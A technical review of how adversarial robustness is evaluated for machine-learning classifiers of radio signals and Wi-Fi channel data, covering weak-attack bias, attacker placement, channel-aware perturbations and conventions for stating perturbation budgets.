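# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of machine-learning models in signal processing: weak attacks and reporting standards

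## What a robustness figure measures and why a weak attack inflates it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when somebody slightly alters its inputs to make it err. Researchers usually report it as the percentage of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The field first developed in image recognition, where adding a faint, computed pattern to a photograph of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon. Researchers now also study robustness in networks that classify radio signals, speech and biomedical recordings.

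A robustness percentage depends on both the model and the attack used to test it. A high percentage can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak, and readers cannot tell which from the percentage alone.

### The networks and their inputs

A radio transmitter carries data by varying the amplitude, frequency or phase of a wave, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. Automatic modulation classification (AMC) means identifying that scheme from the received signal alone. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) frames the task as a choice among K candidate modulations. A receiver has to identify the modulation of an unknown signal before it can demodulate it, and network operators can also use AMC to track down interference.

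The input to an AMC network is usually a sequence of I/Q samples, each a pair of real numbers (in-phase and quadrature) that records a radio signal at one instant. VT-CNN2, the network that Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, takes 128 of these pairs (256 numbers), scores each of 11 modulations, and picks the one with the highest score. The network in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) takes 1,024 pairs and distinguishes 24 modulations.

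A transmitter-fingerprinting network also works on received radio samples, but it identifies the device that sent them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* that manufacturing variation in oscillators, mixers and power amplifiers gives each transmitter's waveform a slight distortion of its own, too small to disturb communication but large enough for a neural network to learn. In *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), the input is a 2 by 256 matrix of I/Q values and the output is a set of probabilities over four radios. The access point uses that output to admit or refuse a device, so an error can let an unauthorized device into the wireless network.

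Wi-Fi sensing uses channel state information (CSI), the receiver's continual estimates of how the path between the antennas has changed the amplitude and phase of the signal on each subcarrier. Subcarriers are the narrow slices of frequency into which Wi-Fi divides its band. A person who walks, waves or falls changes the way radio waves bounce around the room, which changes the CSI. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) describes the network's input as one complex number per antenna pair and subcarrier, typically sampled 1,000 to 10,000 times a second. The network maps this sequence to an activity, a gesture or a person's identity.

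### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal δ computed to make a network that labels x correctly mislabel x + δ. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh et al., 2020) gives an example in which adding a perturbation makes a classifier mistake a QPSK signal for 16-QAM. QPSK carries data in four phases, while 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude. The perturbation differs from noise in its direction, because the attacker picks, from the many ways to change the input's 256 numbers, one along which the network's scores change fast. Sadeghi and Larsson found that Gaussian jamming noise did far less damage than a computed perturbation of the same power.

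A perturbation counts as small if it stays within the budget, which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, in a stated unit. Radio papers often express the budget as the perturbation's power relative to that of the signal or the noise. Without a budget, the evaluation is meaningless, because an attacker with enough power can bury the signal and make every classifier fail. The true label stays the same however strong the perturbation is, because the transmitter sets the modulation.

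### Robust accuracy is a minimum

Let B be the set of perturbations within the budget, and let c(x, y) equal 1 if the model gives signal x its true label y, and 0 otherwise. For N test signals the robust accuracy is

R(B) = (1/N) Σᵢ min { c(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : δ in B }

Because of the minimum, a signal counts toward R(B) only if the model labels it correctly under every perturbation in B. B includes the zero perturbation, so R(B) cannot exceed the model's ordinary accuracy.

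An attacker cannot find the minimum by trying every option. Even an attacker on VT-CNN2 who could only raise or lower each of the 256 numbers by a fixed amount would have 2²⁵⁶ options, about 10⁷⁷. Random sampling does not help much either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred or a few thousand random draws estimate an average well, but finding a worst case requires a search. If a system fails one time in a billion, for example, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

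So the evaluator runs an attack A. For each signal it returns one perturbation A(xᵢ) from B, and the evaluator reports

M(A) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ + A(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each term of M(A) is at least as large as the matching term of R(B), because A(xᵢ) is one member of B, and c at one member cannot be lower than its minimum over B. Summing the terms gives M(A) ≥ R(B), so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. The two are equal only if the attack found a harmful perturbation for every signal that has one.

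Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean signals correctly, and 500 of those 900 have a harmful perturbation within the budget. The model's true robust accuracy is 40%. An attack that finds harmful perturbations for only 300 of the 500 yields a reported figure of 60%. An attack that finds none because of a programming error yields 90%, so the model appears unaffected. A second model with the same clean accuracy but only 300 vulnerable signals would also score 60% under an attack that finds all 300, even though it is more robust than the first.

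A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a perturbation changes the label, anyone can rerun it and confirm the result, but a search that finds no such perturbation could mean either that the signal is robust or that the search was bad. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works but can only try some of them.

The inequality holds for a fixed set B, but the choice of B can also be wrong. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that attacks on Wi-Fi sensing succeeded far less often once the perturbations had to obey physical constraints on the signal. They conclude that the usual unconstrained attacks, applied directly to the network's input, substantially overstate what an attacker could do over the air. An evaluation can therefore be at once too harsh, because B contains signals that no transmitter could deliver,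 and too lenient, because the attack searched B badly, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### What the attacker knows and wants

By definition, R(B) does not depend on what the attacker knows. For a given B, that knowledge affects only how well the attacker searches. This is why Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness to a fully informed attacker implies robustness to an ignorant one, but not necessarily the reverse.

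In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input number. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, sometimes the scores and sometimes just the final label, and tries many inputs to work out which way to change the input. Adesina and colleagues note that a radio attacker usually cannot query the victim's classifier and has to infer its decisions from how the system behaves. In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids queries by computing the perturbation on a substitute model and applying it to the real one, hoping that both make the same mistakes.

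A universal perturbation is a single δ applied to many different signals, which suits an attacker who cannot know in advance what the victim will transmit. The search is much narrower because the same δ must be used for every signal, so accuracy under even the best universal perturbation cannot be lower than R(B) and may be much higher. Universal attacks can still be harmful. Ma and colleagues computed one using a substitute model and substitute devices, with almost no prior knowledge of the victim, and 81.7% of packets were misclassified.

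Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label the attacker chose, such as the identity of one particular authorized device. Robust accuracy as defined above treats any wrong label as an error. The failure rate of a targeted attack does not measure it, because a perturbation can miss the chosen label and still produce another wrong one.

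### How radio inherited its attacks

Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 attack on VT-CNN2 was an early and important one in radio. They started with the fast gradient method from image recognition, which computes one gradient and takes one step along it, and noted that its success rate is low. They improved it by computing a separate direction towards each of the 11 classes, using repeated halving to find how far along each direction the label changes, and keeping the shortest perturbation. With perturbations about as powerful as the background noise, this attack could cause 100% misclassification at all three signal-to-noise ratios they plotted.

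That result shows conclusively that the network is fragile, but the same algorithm has obvious limits as a way to measure robustness. It searches along 11 straight lines in a 256-dimensional space, all starting from the clean signal, so its failure on another network would be little evidence that the network is robust.

Work on other radio tasks followed. A review by Adesina and colleagues already listed attacks on spectrum sensing, channel feedback and device identification. Yang, Zou and Xie (2022) believed their paper, *SecureSense*, was the first study of adversarial attacks on wireless activity recognition. The attack methods changed little, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes observe that the early gradient attacks, designed for images, remain the most widely used.

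Recent defence papers on automatic modulation classification (AMC) follow practice from image recognition. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) reports accuracy under four attacks familiar from that field, three of them at perturbation levels from 0.025 to 0.1. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* trains its comparison model on perturbations from ten gradient steps, with the change to any single I/Q value capped at 0.16. A cap per value is the natural limit for pixels, but Sadeghi and Larsson had preferred a limit on total power, which a transmitter has to supply.

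It is reasonable to borrow existing attacks, but the choice of attack affects the robustness figure. On one fingerprinting network, Ma and colleagues misclassified 87.2% of packets with the one-step attack and 96.2% with an iterative version that takes many smaller steps. These rates cover all test packets, so the remaining accuracy was 12.8% and 3.8%, respectively. If the two attacks had equal budgets, a reader who saw only the one-step result would think the network was more than three times as robust as it was under the iterative attack.

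### The warning of 2018

Image-recognition researchers had already met this problem by the time radio researchers adopted their methods. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalised it in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define the true adversarial risk as the worst loss within the budget, averaged over test inputs. Papers report a surrogate, the average loss under one particular attack, which is "biased downwards". If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is one minus accuracy, so this bias is the same inequality as before, M(A) ≥ R(B). Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two risks the model's obscurity to that attack, which was 20 percentage points in the invented example above.

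Their plainest demonstration involves no defence at all. They took an ordinary image classifier with 75% accuracy, fixed the budget at 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, and ran three attacks that estimate slopes by trial evaluations instead of gradients (SPSA, NES and ZOO). The only thing they varied within each attack was the number of estimates per step. These are the accuracies that remained on 100 test images:

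| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

All twelve cells are for the same model, and its true robust accuracy is zero, as shown in the bottom row. An evaluator who stopped at the top-right cell would have reported 72%, three points below the model's accuracy without an attack.

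Uesato and colleagues retested five published defences with stronger attacks. One was a denoiser that had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, all computed without knowledge of it. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 0%. The accuracy of three others fell from 75% to about 10%, from 36% to about 1%, and from 15% to 0%. The original evaluations had relied heavily on transfer attacks, which are computed on a substitute model. Uesato and colleagues note that even a model with no real robustness can show any accuracy between zero and its clean accuracy under such attacks, depending on how closely the substitute resembles it.

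Authors before Uesato and colleagues had described models whose gradients mislead an attack, and the group acknowledges that Athalye and others published similar conclusions while it was finishing its own paper. A year later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that most proposed defences soon turn out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

All of this evidence comes from photographs. The inequality also holds for I/Q samples and CSI, because its derivation does not depend on what the numbers represent. However, the size of the gap may not be assumed to be the same, and must be measured in experiments on signal classifiers.

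The fifth defence, adversarial training, held up. It trains the network on perturbed inputs, and it had scored 47% against a gradient attack. It scored 51% against the gradient-free SPSA attack, and SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack had failed for only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues thought this far from conclusive, but the two attacks search in different ways and found nearly the same fragile inputs, which is some reason to think that the 47% was not far above the true figure.

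## Stating where the attacker sits and what the radio channel does to the attack

A transmitted radio signal reflects off walls and vehicles, picks up noise and passes through the receiver's electronics before it reaches a classifier. An attacker who adds a perturbation at the end of this path controls exactly what the model receives, but the rest of the path alters any perturbation added earlier. The evaluator therefore has to decide where the perturbation enters before choosing an attack.

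### Where the perturbation enters

The simplest choice is to place the attacker at the model input, where the evaluator adds δ to the stored I/Q samples just before the network processes them. Taken literally, this setup means the attacker is already inside the receiver. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes mention operating-system malware and hardware Trojans as ways to gain that access.

A perturbation can also enter at the transmitter. Here the attacker is usually the sender, who wants to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper or from a jammer that uses AMC to pick its targets. The sender must also ensure that the intended receiver can still decode the message. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, found that perturbations transmitted 14 dB below the signal (about 4% of its power) raised the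 bit error rate by less than 1% compared with noise of the same power.

The third possibility is that the attacker transmits from a separate antenna. This requires no access to either device, because the attacker transmits at the same time as the legitimate transmitter and the two waves add at the receiver. It is the most plausible position for an outsider, but also the hardest to attack from, since the perturbation reaches the receiver over its own path.

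### The "robustness" and "security" frameworks

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, proposed that AMC papers report two tests. Their robustness framework adds the perturbation directly before the model, as image researchers do. Their security framework assumes that the signal passes through several relay antennas, one of which the attacker has compromised. Noise that the attacker cannot predict enters after that relay. Maroto et al. simulate this noise by adding Gaussian noise to the perturbed signal at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB, so the noise has a hundredth of the signal's power.

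The first test shows which features a model depends on, and they argue that a model that passes it will also be secure against an attacker with less control. The second estimates how much damage an attacker could do from further away, and a model that fails the first test may still pass it.

The gap between the two results depends on the model. With a perturbation 25 dB below the signal, a small convolutional network on the RML2018.01a dataset (24 modulations) kept 9.9% accuracy in the robustness framework and 13.1% in the security framework. A second paper, *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021), reports 24.6% and 34.1% for a larger residual network on the same data. The added noise in these tests was about three times as powerful as the perturbation, yet most of the loss of accuracy remained.

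On the older RML2016.10a data the order reversed, with accuracy of 44.4% in the robustness framework and 42.2% in the security framework. This is probably because noise alone lowers accuracy somewhat. The argument from robustness to security therefore holds only if the model tolerates the ordinary noise added to the attack.

The small gaps in Maroto and colleagues' first paper are not enough to support their conclusion that perturbations can fool the network whatever the channel conditions. Gaussian noise at 20 dB blurs a perturbation slightly but does not change its phase or strength, whereas real channels change both. *SafeAMC* leaves fading channels to future work.

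### What the attacker knows

Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, consider attackers who know less than a white-box attacker would. Under architecture uncertainty, the attacker does not know what kind of network the receiver runs. Under domain uncertainty, the attacker does not know whether the network takes I/Q samples over time or their discrete Fourier transform, which gives the signal's strength and phase at each frequency. An attacker may face both.

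They trained four kinds of network on both representations and found that perturbations did not transfer directly between time and frequency, and that transfer between architectures varied widely. They built a defence on these findings. However, the Fourier transform loses no information, so every perturbation of the I/Q samples has an exact counterpart in frequency, with the same power up to a constant. A frequency-domain model is therefore exposed to the same set of possible perturbations as a time-domain model, and an attacker who knows about the transform can compute gradients through it.

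An attacker with a separate antenna needs more information. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, start with an attacker who knows the model, the signal arriving at the receiver and the channel from the attacker's antenna to the receiver. They then remove these assumptions in turn, but their per-signal attacks still assume that the perturbation arrives synchronised with the signal.

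### Why the perturbation arrives with the wrong phase and size

Kim and colleagues write the received signal as

r = H_t x + H_a δ + n

Here x is the transmitted signal, δ is the attacker's transmission and n is the noise. H_t and H_a contain the channel gains from the transmitter and the attacker, one complex number per sample. If each I/Q pair is also written as a complex number, a gain h = a·e^(jφ) multiplies a sample's amplitude by a and shifts its phase by φ.

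Let g be the gradient of the model's loss, taken at the signal that would arrive without an attack. If a small perturbation v arrives at the receiver, the loss rises by about

Σⱼ Re(gⱼ* vⱼ)

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. An attacker who ignores the channel sends δ = εg/‖g‖, where ε² is the power budget, and expects a rise of ε‖g‖. Suppose that all samples have the same gain a·e^(jφ). The actual rise is then ε‖g‖·a·cos φ. With a = 0.1 and φ = 60°, the attacker gets 5% of the planned effect. At 90° the first-order effect is zero, and at 180° the perturbation lowers the loss and helps the classifier. If the phase varies from sample to sample, some contributions raise the loss while others lower it, and they partly cancel.

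An attacker who knows the channel can correct for this. For a fixed transmit power, the loss rises most when δⱼ is proportional to hⱼ* gⱼ. Multiplying by the conjugate gain cancels the phase rotation in advance and puts most of the power where the channel is strong. Kim and colleagues call this the maximum received perturbation power (MRPP) attack. It is the ordinary gradient attack with the gradient taken at the attacker's antenna instead of at the model input.

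Dividing by the gain wastes power, although it is the more obvious correction. For two samples with equal gradients and gains of 1 and 0.1, division sends ten times the amplitude through the weak gain to deliver the intended shape. At the same transmit power, it raises the loss only a fifth as much as the MRPP attack.

### Attacks computed with the channel in mind

Kim and colleagues tested these attacks on VT-CNN2 with the 11 modulations of RML2016.10a, mostly at an SNR of 10 dB. The simulated channel from the attacker combined Rayleigh fading, in which reflections add up to a random gain; shadowing, the slower variation caused by obstacles; and path loss, the weakening of a signal with distance. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), the power of the perturbation relative to that of the noise.

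At low PNR, Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, which ignores the channel, barely reduced accuracy. The MRPP attack reduced it sharply, and dividing by the gain was less effective, as the arithmetic above suggests. An untargeted MRPP attack that takes several gradient steps did best at most power levels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its being free to perturb the signal in any direction, while the targeted version can only choose among the directions towards ten wrong labels.

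Knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation built from 40 previously collected signals, with exact channel knowledge, outperformed the attack built with the exact signal but only the channel's statistics. A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel, but one designed for both channels together could fool both receivers.

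This matters when interpreting a failed attack. If Kim and colleagues had run only the older attack over their simulated channel, VT-CNN2 would have looked robust over the air at low power, although the channel-aware attack showed that it was not.

### When the attacker knows only the channel's statistics

Exact channel knowledge is a generous assumption, because the gain can change when anything in the surroundings moves. An attacker who has only its probability distribution has to choose δ before the channel takes its value. That changes the quantity under measurement. Robust accuracy as defined for a fixed set of received perturbations does not depend on the attacker's knowledge. With a random channel it does. For one signal, with c as before (1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one) and E the average over channels H:

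- attacker knows the channel: E[ min over δ of c(r₀ + Hδ, y) ]
- attacker knows the distribution: min over δ of E[ c(r₀ + Hδ, y) ]

Here r₀ is the signal received without an attack. The first quantity cannot exceed the second, because an attacker who sees the channel can fit a new δ to each channel. The two quantities measure different things, so a paper has to state which one it estimates.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard way to search for the second. At each step the evaluator draws K channels at random, passes the current δ through each, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the transmitted δ, and averages:

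(1/K) Σₖ Hₖ* ∇L(r₀ + Hₖδ)

The evaluator then moves δ along this average, scales it back to the power budget and repeats with fresh draws. Under Rayleigh fading, a first step from δ = 0 is useless. All K gradients there are the same vector g multiplied by random gains with uniformly random phase, so they average to zero apart from sampling error. The search has to start from a non-zero δ and take many steps to use the differences in gradient between channels.

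To handle a random channel, Kim and colleagues instead draw N channels, compute a separate perturbation for each, and use principal component analysis to extract the main direction the perturbations share. This takes little computation, but it includes no test of whether the shared direction works across the channels, whereas EOT directly optimises the perturbation to work across them.

Sinha and Soysal, in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, reused this procedure, again with VT-CNN2 and an SNR of 10 dB. One attacker knew the exact channel, while the other knew the statistics of the fading and shadowing but had to guess the path loss, assuming a distance of 10 units and a path-loss exponent of 2.7 (the exponent sets how fast power falls with distance). The table gives the transmit power each attacker used when aiming for a perturbation as powerful as the noise at the receiver.

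| True distance | 1 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact channel known | −24 dB | −7 dB | 4 dB | 26 dB | 30 dB |
| Statistics known | 4 dB | 4 dB | 4 dB | 4 dB | 4 dB |

The first attacker succeeded at every distance. The second failed when the receiver was further away than assumed. When the receiver was closer, the second attacker succeeded, but with a signal strong enough to risk detection. Sinha and Soysal conclude that such attacks are likely to fail without a precise estimate of distance.

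Much of this difference comes from power. At a distance of 100, the second attacker transmits 26 dB less than the first, a factor of about 400, so the comparison is between an attacker with no power limit and one with a fixed transmitter. A fairer test would give both the same maximum power. The results without path loss better isolate the value of channel knowledge, and the second attacker still did much worse in them. But both attackers combined perturbations from single gradient steps, and random phase defeats a single step. An attack that averages gradients over many steps might have done better, so "not robust" is a safer description of these attacks than of channel-aware attacks in general.

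In *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue that conventional attacks often fail under random channels and that assessments based on them are inaccurate. They treat the search for a perturbation as an optimisation over random channels, with one algorithm for each of two channel types. For Gaussian channels, whose samples vary little, they aggregate gradients from many samples, much as EOT does. For Rayleigh channels, whose samples are widely scattered, they first group correlated samples and then optimise within each group. The grouping makes sense because gradients from very different channels can point in opposite directions and cancel, as described above. They validated both algorithms in simulated and physical channels.

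### Over-the-air tests

Sandler and colleagues trained a residual network on 24 modulations and compared three attacks on it. One computed a perturbation for each signal in 50 gradient steps, one used a single universal perturbation, and one used a separate universal perturbation for each modulation. In simulation, they then added Gaussian noise to the perturbed signals. With enough noise, accuracy under either universal attack was the same as under noise alone. The per-signal attack still worked when the noise was as powerful as the perturbation.

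The per-signal result shows that harmful perturbations of the same size still existed despite the channel noise. An evaluator who had tried only universal perturbations might have wrongly concluded that the noise protects the model. An attacker might not be able to use the per-signal perturbations, however, because computing 50 gradient steps for every signal is too slow for a live radio link.

The physical tests used two software-defined radios at 5 GHz, between 4 and 16 feet apart. Accuracy at 4 feet was 5.4% lower than in simulation for clean signals and 3.7% lower for perturbed ones. The signal weakened by 11.8 dB between 4 and 16 feet, but accuracy changed by less than 1% for both kinds of signal.

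That stability is little evidence of how an attack from a separate antenna would perform. When the signal and the perturbation leave the same transmitter, H_t and H_a are equal and the receiver gets H(x + δ) + n. Distance weakens both equally, and their relative phase does not change. The conditions were also favourable. The recordings had an SNR above 25 dB, and a cable joined the two radios' clocks, which removed the frequency offset that independent radios would have.

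Sandler and colleagues ran one test in which a separate device sent the perturbation at random delays relative to the signal. The attack was only moderately less effective. They had computed the universal perturbation while applying random phase shifts to the signals, a step they describe as crucial. This is the same idea as averaging over channels, restricted to phase, and it weakens any general claim that attackers need exact channel knowledge. However, the test covered only distances within a single room.

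### Wi-Fi sensing under physical constraints

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes add the perturbation digitally, after the receiver has extracted the channel estimates (CSI), and restrict it to shapes a radio channel might produce. They add it at this stage because the receiver's gain control and synchronisation are not differentiable, which prevents an ordinary gradient attack on the signal at the antenna.

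They trained five architectures: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small convolutional network LeNet, a recurrent network (BiLSTM), ResNet18 and the attention-based TimeSformer. Two of the four datasets come from NTU-Fi, a laboratory collection, one with 6 activities and one with 14 people. The other two come from CSI-Bench, which was recorded with commercial devices in everyday surroundings, one with 5 activities and one with 5 people.

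The white-box attack was APGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, run for 100 steps from 5 random starts. Budgets ranged from 40 dB below the signal to 5 dB below it. In the constrained version, each update passes through these operations:

1. Multiply the perturbation by a correlation matrix across subcarriers, so that neighbouring frequencies change together, as they do when echoes arrive spread over a short time.
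2. Smooth it over time with a Gaussian filter, because a channel cannot change faster than the movement in the room allows.
3. Mix it across antennas according to the correlation measured in the clean data.
4. Penalise perturbed data whose distribution departs from that of clean data.
5. Scale the result down if it exceeds the power budget.

The mean success rates below are in percent. White-box and transfer results are averaged over models and four budgets, and universal results are only for 10 dB below the signal.

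| Attack | Activity, NTU-Fi | Activity, CSI-Bench | Identity, NTU-Fi | Identity, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, unconstrained | 53.5 | 75.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| White-box, constrained | 27.1 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Transfer, unconstrained | 8.8 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Transfer, constrained | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Universal, unconstrained | 59.1 | 72.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| Universal, constrained | 30.3 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

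For activity recognition, the constraints cut white-box success by half to three quarters. The paper concludes mainly from this drop that unconstrained attacks overstate the danger over the air, and the direction of that inference is reasonable. Its figures show the unconstrained attack targeting particular subcarriers and moments more precisely than any transmitter could.

The size of the drop is less certain, because the constraints may also have weakened the search. A true projection doesn't change a perturbation that already satisfies the constraint. The first three operations instead filter the perturbation again at every step, so they may gradually smooth away what the attack finds early on. A cleaner method would optimise an unconstrained signal, filter it once before passing it to the model and compute gradients through the filter. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe the constraints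 as a proxy that they still need to validate against real wireless attacks.

### Is person identification inherently resistant?

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used untargeted attacks on activity recognition but targeted attacks on identification, because they had in mind an intruder impersonating a particular person. They called identification inherently resistant because attacks on it had low success rates, but targeted attacks are harder, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the task from that of the attacker's goal.

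How much this matters depends on how they counted successes. The attack tried up to five target identities per signal. If reaching any of them counted as a success, the targeted goal hardly matters on CSI-Bench, where there are only four wrong identities and the attack tried them all. If they averaged over pairs of true and target identity, as their phrase "pairwise targeted attacks" suggests, the rates understate how often an attacker can make the model err. Their description of the method supports the first reading, but their discussion of the results supports the second.

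Their defence results add to the doubt. After adversarial training on NTU-Fi, the identification models averaged 95.8% accuracy on clean signals and 99.9% under attack. Robust accuracy as usually defined cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the 99.9% must measure something else, perhaps the share of signals on which the attack missed its target.

Two results also suggest that the search was incomplete. On CSI-Bench identification, success rose from 2.2% to 5.4% when the constraints were added. Every constrained perturbation also lies within the unconstrained budget, so a complete unconstrained search on the same signals could not have done worse. At 10 dB below the signal, universal perturbations succeeded on 5.5% of signals and the white-box attack on 1.4%, averaged over both constraint settings, even though an attacker who can tailor a perturbation to each signal could also use the universal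 one. The budgets differ slightly because the universal attack takes its limit from the average signal strength, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. A difference in goal might explain it if the universal attack was untargeted.

The same check casts doubt on another of their findings, that the simple MLP is the most robust architecture. On NTU-Fi activity recognition, where all attacks were untargeted, white-box attacks on the MLP succeeded 4.2% of the time (standard deviation 2.6 points), while universal perturbations succeeded 34.3% of the time. The white-box attack evidently missed many perturbations that work.

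Identification may still be easier to defend. The models identified people almost perfectly on clean data, and transfer attacks almost never succeeded. Running the untargeted attack on identification and the targeted one on activity recognition, with the same loss function and the same rule for counting success, would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the attack's goal. Adding every successful constrained or universal perturbation to the unconstrained count would take almost no extra work and would remove the contradictions in the current figures.

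## Measuring the size of the perturbation in units others can use

If researchers limit the change to each I and Q value to 0.1, the perturbation's maximum power could be a fiftieth of the signal's or two and a half times the signal's, depending on how they scaled the data. Other groups can use a stated limit only if they can convert it into their own units.

### Norms and power ratios

For a signal x of N complex samples, the perturbation δ contains 2N real numbers. Researchers usually limit its size with one of two norms:

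- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all 2N numbers.
- The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among them.

The squared L2 norm of a perturbation is its energy, and dividing that by N gives the mean power P_δ. An L2 budget therefore limits total power, which is the constraint Sadeghi and Larsson preferred. *Adversarial attacks and defenses for digital communication signals identification* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies an L-infinity budget, which caps the size of each value, to modulation classification.

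Whether a perturbation of I/Q data stays within an L-infinity budget can depend on the receiver's phase reference. A perturbation of 0.1 on both I and Q has an amplitude of 0.14. If the phase reference turns by 45°, the whole 0.14 is on one axis and exceeds a cap of 0.1, although the radio wave is the same. The L2 norm does not change under such a rotation.

Sadeghi and Larsson also proposed two power ratios, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and the PNR. With P_x as the signal power and P_n as the noise power, they are, in decibels:

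PSR = 10 log₁₀(P_δ / P_x)

PNR = 10 log₁₀(P_δ / P_n)

Since P_δ/P_n = (P_δ/P_x) × (P_x/P_n), and a logarithm turns a product into a sum,

PNR = PSR + SNR

These conversions follow from the definitions:

| Given | Result |
|---|---|
| L2 budget ε | PSR = 20 log₁₀(ε / ‖x‖₂) |
| PSR of p dB | L2 norm = ‖x‖₂ × 10^(p/20) |
| L-infinity budget ε | PSR ≤ 10 log₁₀(2ε² / P_x) |

The last row is an inequality because the power reaches 2ε² per complex sample only if every I and Q value moves by the full ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that moves each value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, normally reaches this maximum, but iterative attacks may use less power.

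Two budgets with the same maximum power still allow different perturbations. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 on 256 numbers permits an L2 norm of up to 0.1 × √256 = 1.6. An L2 budget of 1.6 permits all the same perturbations, plus others that put most of their power into a few samples. An L2 budget of 0.1 permits only perturbations that the L-infinity budget also permits. Robust accuracy under the L-infinity budget is therefore at least as high as under the L2 budget of 1.6 and at most as high as under the L2 budget of 0.1. These two L2 budgets are 24 dB apart, so a result for one norm puts only loose limits on the result for the other.

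### Two worked examples

Suppose a paper states an L2 budget of 1 for signals of 128 complex samples. If the signals have unit mean power, each has an energy of 128 and an L2 norm of about 11.3. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is then 20 log₁₀(1/11.3), or about −21 dB, so the perturbation has less than 1% of the signal's power. If the signals instead have unit energy, each has an L2 norm of 1, and the same budget gives a PSR of 0 dB, so the perturbation can be as strong as the signal.

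Signal length matters too. At unit mean power, a budget of 1 on 1,024 samples is a PSR of −30 dB.

An L-infinity budget of 0.1 on I and Q limits the perturbation's power to 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. If the signal has unit mean power, the PSR is at most −17 dB, and at an SNR of 10 dB the PNR is at most −7 dB. Many machine-learning pipelines instead standardise each input channel to zero mean and unit variance, which makes the signal power 2 and lowers the maximum PSR to −20 dB. If signals of 128 samples are scaled to unit energy, the maximum PSR is +4 dB.

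Scaling can differ even within one study. In *Synthetic Wireless Signal Generation for Neural Network Algorithms*, Burns, Martin and colleagues scaled their simulated files to between −1 and 1 but left their over-the-air recordings as the receiver delivered them. Attacks with the same L-infinity budget would therefore differ in strength between the two sets.

### Which power goes into the ratio

A PSR avoids these scaling problems only if everyone calculates it the same way. For example, the ratio can be fixed for each signal or for the dataset as a whole. Suppose half the signals have a power of 0.1 and half have 1.9. A perturbation power of 0.01 is −20 dB relative to the average signal power of 1, but it is −10 dB for the weak signals and about −23 dB for the strong ones. Averaging the individual power ratios gives −13 dB. A fixed perturbation power suits an attacker who transmits at constant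 power, while a fixed PSR for each signal assumes that the attacker adjusts the power to match.

Another choice is what counts as signal. Stored I/Q samples usually contain noise already, so their measured power is P_x + P_n. Using that sum as the signal power makes the PSR look lower than it is by 10 log₁₀(1 + P_n/P_x):

| SNR | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR too low by | 0.04 dB | 0.4 dB | 3.0 dB | 10.4 dB |

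The error is negligible for strong signals but serious for weak ones. Sadeghi and Larsson define PSR by "signal power" without saying whether they removed the noise first.

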